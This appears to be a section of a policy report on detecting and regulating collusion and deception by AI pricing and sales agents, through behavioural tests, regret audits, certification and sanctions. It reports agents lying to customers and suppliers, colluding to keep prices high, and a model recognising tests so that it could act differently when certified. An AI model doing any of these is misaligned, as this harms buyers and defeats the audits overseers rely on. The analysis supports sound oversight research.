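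Sales agents need a different combination, because their lies depend more on the model and less on the number of competitors. The model's developer could test for deception in realistic sales work, as the Code of Practice already allows, and give the results to the firms that build on the model. Those firms could then test their own instructions and tools. At present, a vending company that switches from GPT-6 Astra to the cheaper GPT-6 Sol has no legal right to learn from the developer that the new model is more likely to lie.

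## Can tests of behaviour reveal a learned strategy?

Tests of behaviour can reveal some learned strategies that aren't apparent from a system's purpose and general ability. Tests with simulated customers and suppliers can expose an agent that lies. Tacit collusion is harder to find because it depends on the rival, and the most precise test for it needs good information about costs and a very large number of sales.

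A behavioural test can also give the same program different results in different markets, which suits pricing.

### Banning pricing algorithms by what they do

Courts look for communication between rivals partly because they can't observe what a manager is thinking. Harrington (2019) argues in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* that software removes this obstacle, because an investigator can read a pricing program or run it. He proposes banning pricing algorithms with certain properties, even if the firms never agreed on anything. He suggests that the US Federal Trade Commission could enforce the ban under its power against "unfair methods of competition".

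The property Harrington has in mind is a scheme that rewards rivals for high prices and punishes them for low ones. In a market with two sellers and two possible prices, a regulator could ban any program that reacts to its rival's last price. He doesn't recommend this rule for real markets, where a firm may need rivals' prices to estimate demand.

Researchers would look for a better rule by running learning programs in many simulated markets and identifying properties that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. They would then forbid those properties and rerun the simulations to check that high prices become rarer and competitive prices are not distorted. Harrington is hopeful because the features that make pricing software efficient, such as quick reactions to changes in stock, do little to help collusion.

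If collusion is rare, even a good test could flag more innocent programs than colluding ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 programs collude, and a test flags 80% of those and 4% of the rest. It would flag 16 colluding programs and about 39 innocent ones.

Harrington's focus on punishment also looks too narrow now. A ban on punishment schemes would miss bidders that keep bids low without any record of their rivals' moves, and sellers that haven't found a profitable way to undercut.

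### Auditing a seller's own records

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that works regardless of what keeps prices high. An auditor checks whether a seller's prices were close to the most profitable ones available, given what its rivals were charging at the time.

The test measures regret, the extra profit a seller would have made by choosing differently. For each price the seller used, the auditor looks at the rounds in which it charged that price and finds the single replacement that would have earned most in them. Adding up these gains and averaging over all rounds gives the calibrated regret:

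R = Σₚ max_q (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(p) [(q − c) xₜ(q) − (p − c) xₜ(p)].

- p is a price the seller used, q is a possible replacement, and c is the unit cost.
- T is the number of rounds.
- πₜ(p) is the probability with which the program chose price p in round t.
- xₜ(q) is what the seller would have sold at price q in round t, with rivals' prices unchanged.

Suppose a product costs an online shop €5, and the shop can charge €7, €8 or €9 for it. Its program picks a price at random for each visitor, usually €9. A rival always charges €9.

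| Price | How often the shop charges it | Visitors who buy | Profit per visitor | Gain from charging €8 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €7 | 10% | 90% | €1.80 | €0.60 |
| €8 | 10% | 80% | €2.40 | €0 |
| €9 | 80% | 50% | €2.00 | €0.40 |

The shop's regret is 0.1 × €0.60 + 0.1 × €0 + 0.8 × €0.40 = €0.38 per visitor. A seller passes if its estimated regret, plus a margin for error, is at most twice the regulator's target. With a target of €0.10, the limit is €0.20, so the shop fails.

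Each visitor sees only one price, so the auditor can't observe the share of visitors who would buy at each price, but can estimate it because the program chooses prices at random. Since only one visitor in ten sees €8, the auditor counts each sale at that price as ten sales. Of 1,000 visitors, about 100 see €8 and 80 of them buy, so the estimate is 80 × 10 / 1,000, or 80%. This weighting also works when the program keeps changing its probabilities.

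The shop may charge €9 to avoid a price war, or because its program hasn't learned that €8 earns more. It fails the test in both cases, because the calculation ignores how rivals might react later. A regulator therefore wouldn't have to determine whether high prices come from the threat of punishment by rivals or from a program that hasn't explored other prices enough.

But a shop that merely prices badly would fail too. Hartline and colleagues accept that failing doesn't prove collusion. They argue that the law can still require sellers to pass, because good pricing algorithms are readily available. That seems reasonable for a large online retailer, but harsh for a small shop that has connected a language model to its price list.

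A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues reject it because a seller with extra information could pass while colluding. In their example, a seller charges 0.30 to customers it knows won't pay much and 0.66, the same as its rival, to everyone else. No single price would earn more overall. But the seller would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, proved that two sellers can both pass the simpler test while charging high prices, even if neither has extra information.

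### What passing the audit proves

A pass shows that the seller's prices were close to the best response to its rivals for some plausible cost, which may not be the seller's real cost.

Suppose the auditor knows only that the online shop's cost is between €5 and €7. The rules give the seller the benefit of the doubt, so the auditor uses the cost that makes the shop's regret smallest. At that cost, about €6.33, prices of €8 and €9 are equally profitable and regret falls to about €0.07, so with enough data the shop would probably pass.

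The same thing happened in a simulation in the 2025 paper. Two Q-learning programs with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The lower-cost seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a regret limit of 0.006, the seller would pass if the auditor considered a cost of 0.30 plausible.

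An authority could investigate what costs are reasonable in each market, or require software suppliers to log the cost each firm enters. Petrol and electricity would still be hard to audit, because the audit relies on a seller's cost staying the same.

An audit that covers only one seller can also miss high prices of the kind described in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. In the earlier example, the program that learned to charge nearly 10 would pass, because it could hardly do better against a rival that charged 10 half the time. The rival would fail, because it could have charged far more than 4.90 and still made the sale. But an audit limited to AI systems might not cover the rival, whose rule is simple enough to write by hand.

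The audit needs a huge amount of data. Hartline and colleagues guarantee its accuracy once the number of rounds reaches

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

Here k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest of them, r is the target regret, π is the lowest probability the program gives any price, and α is the accepted risk of error. For the online shop, with α at 5%, the formula gives about 104 million visitors. A marketplace with a million visitors a day would need three and a half months. A petrol station that drew a new price every five minutes would need nearly 1,000 years. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so a real audit might need much less data, but the method suits large online markets best.

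The original audit also required sellers to try every price occasionally. The 2025 version lets them avoid some prices, but makes a pessimistic assumption about any price they haven't tried. If the shop had only charged €9, the auditor would assume that every visitor would have bought at €8. At a cost of €5, the auditor would then put the shop's regret at €1. Language-model agents that leave their prices unchanged for hundreds of rounds would have the same problem, so their owners would have to add some random prices.

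### Certifying pricing agents before use

An audit of sales records begins after customers have started to pay. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that agents which reason in writing should need a certificate before they make decisions that affect markets. Firms would have to show that their agents don't undermine competition. The proposal leaves open who would run the tests and what the full set of simulated markets would be, but it sets some conditions:

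- The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers couldn't train models to pass them.
- Each agent would face copies of itself, rivals known to collude and rivals known to compete.
- Examiners would judge the agent by its prices and profits, and it would have to price sensibly near the competitive level.
- The certificate would apply to a fixed template of instructions. Additional instructions or training would void it.

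The condition on sensible pricing matters because a low collusion index can hide high prices, as it did when the DeepSeek-R1 sellers priced badly.

Holding the instructions fixed also makes sense, since Fish and colleagues changed prices substantially with a few lines of text. A certificate for one product, region and set of instructions would be fairly reliable, but a shop with thousands of products might need many of them. A certificate for a model in all its uses would be cheaper but less informative about any particular shop.

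The paper gives early evidence that agents could be made to pass such tests. Steering the DeepSeek-R1 sellers away from collusion lowered their average price to 1.49, almost the competitive level. Steering also worked with three sellers, at different price scales and in larger models from another family, though less well in small ones. The effect was weaker when the researchers steered only some of the sellers. Because steering can also increase collusion, a certified safeguard would have to be hard to reverse.

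### Public rules and sanctions for groups of agents

Another approach is to watch the whole market and penalise suspicious results as they appear. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of language-model agents that each decided how much of two products to make. Sellers in this kind of market can collude by dividing the market between them, each specialising in one product.

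A simple program compared the sellers' output and market shares with fixed thresholds. The rules were public, and a permanent log recorded every decision. A first violation led to a warning. Repeated violations led to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, and finally to a temporary suspension. Sellers who returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits that reduced their fines.

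The researchers rated collusion in each run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). They ran each condition 90 times, using three models alone and in mixed pairs.

| Condition | Average rating | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written prohibition only | 3.0 | 44% |
| Public rules with sanctions | 1.8 | 6% |

Ratings fell for all six combinations of models. The written prohibition was unreliable, and collusion between two GPT-5 Mini agents got worse under it.

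The sanctions are meant to make collusion unprofitable, which happens when the chance of a penalty multiplied by its cost is at least as large as the gain. If collusion earns a seller an extra €100 and is detected 40% of the time, the penalty must be at least €250. But the agents kept breaking the rules. Across the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and only nine runs had no enforcement.

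The result is encouraging, but the ratings depend on market concentration and specialisation, which the program also penalised, so the agents may partly have learned to avoid those signals. Total profits fell by 16%, but that figure includes the fines, so it doesn't show how much customers gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also warn that sellers could game fixed thresholds, and they tested only two-seller markets.

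Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found a similar pattern in the standard pricing market with agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1. When the instructions stressed long-term profit and there was no intervention, prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs. A written warning reduced prices somewhat, and deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought them close to the competitive level. Unlike a fixed fine, damages grow with the overcharge, but they require an estimate of the competitive price.

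### Rivals, learning and recognised tests

The strongest effect in Garra's experiments came from adding a seller that set random prices. A test of the same agents would therefore have looked reassuring with that seller in the market and worrying without it. Changing partners had a similar effect on Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learning programs. Including rivals known to collude should help, because an agent that still competes when it could easily collude has passed a harder test. But two programs may develop a strategy together over months of trading, and an examiner can't easily recreate that history.

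A tester can also cover only a small share of the situations a pricing program may face. Harrington thinks this may be manageable, because a tester studying how the program reacts to rivals could vary only the rivals' prices, for a representative sample of costs and demand. Hartline and colleagues are more sceptical, since real conditions may differ greatly from simulated ones.

Harrington also notes that a program that keeps learning may, by the time an authority tests it, differ from the version that set the suspicious prices. He suggests that firms have their software test itself periodically. A certificate that lapses after further training would be almost useless for a Q-learning program, which changes after every sale.

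Some models also recognise tests, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the simulated vending business. A pricing agent that does so could compete during certification and collude once in use. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars behaved differently during emissions tests. A Q-learning program can't recognise a test on its own, but a dishonest supplier could design it to behave differently when tested.

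A model's written reasoning is not dependable evidence of its strategy or of whether it has recognised a test. The paper suggests looking for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity and steering the model to behave as if it were in use. Auditing real sales avoids much of the problem, because the agent has no separate test to recognise. An agent that competes because it expects an audit of all its sales is doing what the regulator wants.

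### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

Simulated tests of language-model agents can be cheap. All of Garra's experiments cost about $100 in model fees, although a proper certificate would need tests with many more markets and rivals. Reading a program's code takes expert time and may expose trade secrets.

Monitoring requires more data and sacrifices more profit. A seller has to store its prices, sales and pricing probabilities, and sometimes charge a price it expects to be unprofitable. If the online shop lowered its minimum probability for each price from 10% to 1%, it would lose less profit, but the accuracy guarantee would require about 84 times as many visitors.

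Access to data also changes at release. Before it, the supplier has its own software but usually not a competitor's. Afterwards, each seller holds its own records, and an auditor can use them to calculate that seller's regret without its rivals' programs. Marketplaces, advertising auctioneers and electricity market operators can see many sellers or bidders at once, so they could also enforce rules for a whole market.

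| System | What a test before release could catch | What monitoring could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol-station program | Collusion with the rivals in the test, which may not resemble the station opposite | Prices too high to be a best response, if the auditor knows the costs and has enough data |
| Marketplace agent | A general tendency to keep prices high or mislead buyers | High prices across many sellers, and false claims in stored messages |
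| Advertising bidder | Low bids under a particular auction's rules | Low bids that cost the bidder profit |
| Electricity bidder | Holding back output in a simulated market | Plants left idle without a technical reason |
| Vending agent | Lies to simulated customers and suppliers, unless it recognises the test | Lies that contradict stock records or earlier quotes |

A regret audit could be adapted to advertising by replacing the seller's cost with the advertising slot's value to the bidder. If two of Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price bidders both bid 0.30, they would fail a strict audit, because each could earn 0.30 more per auction by bidding 0.35.

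The same audit would be a poor test for the electricity bidder. The power company that tripled its profit by keeping a plant idle would pass with zero regret, because idling the plant was its most profitable choice. An energy regulator would have to check directly whether the plant had a good reason to be idle.

Measuring regret does not detect lies either, since a false quote that wins a discount raises profit. To catch the vending agent lying, an inspector would have to compare the emails it sent to suppliers with the quotes it had received, which is possible only if the company keeps both.
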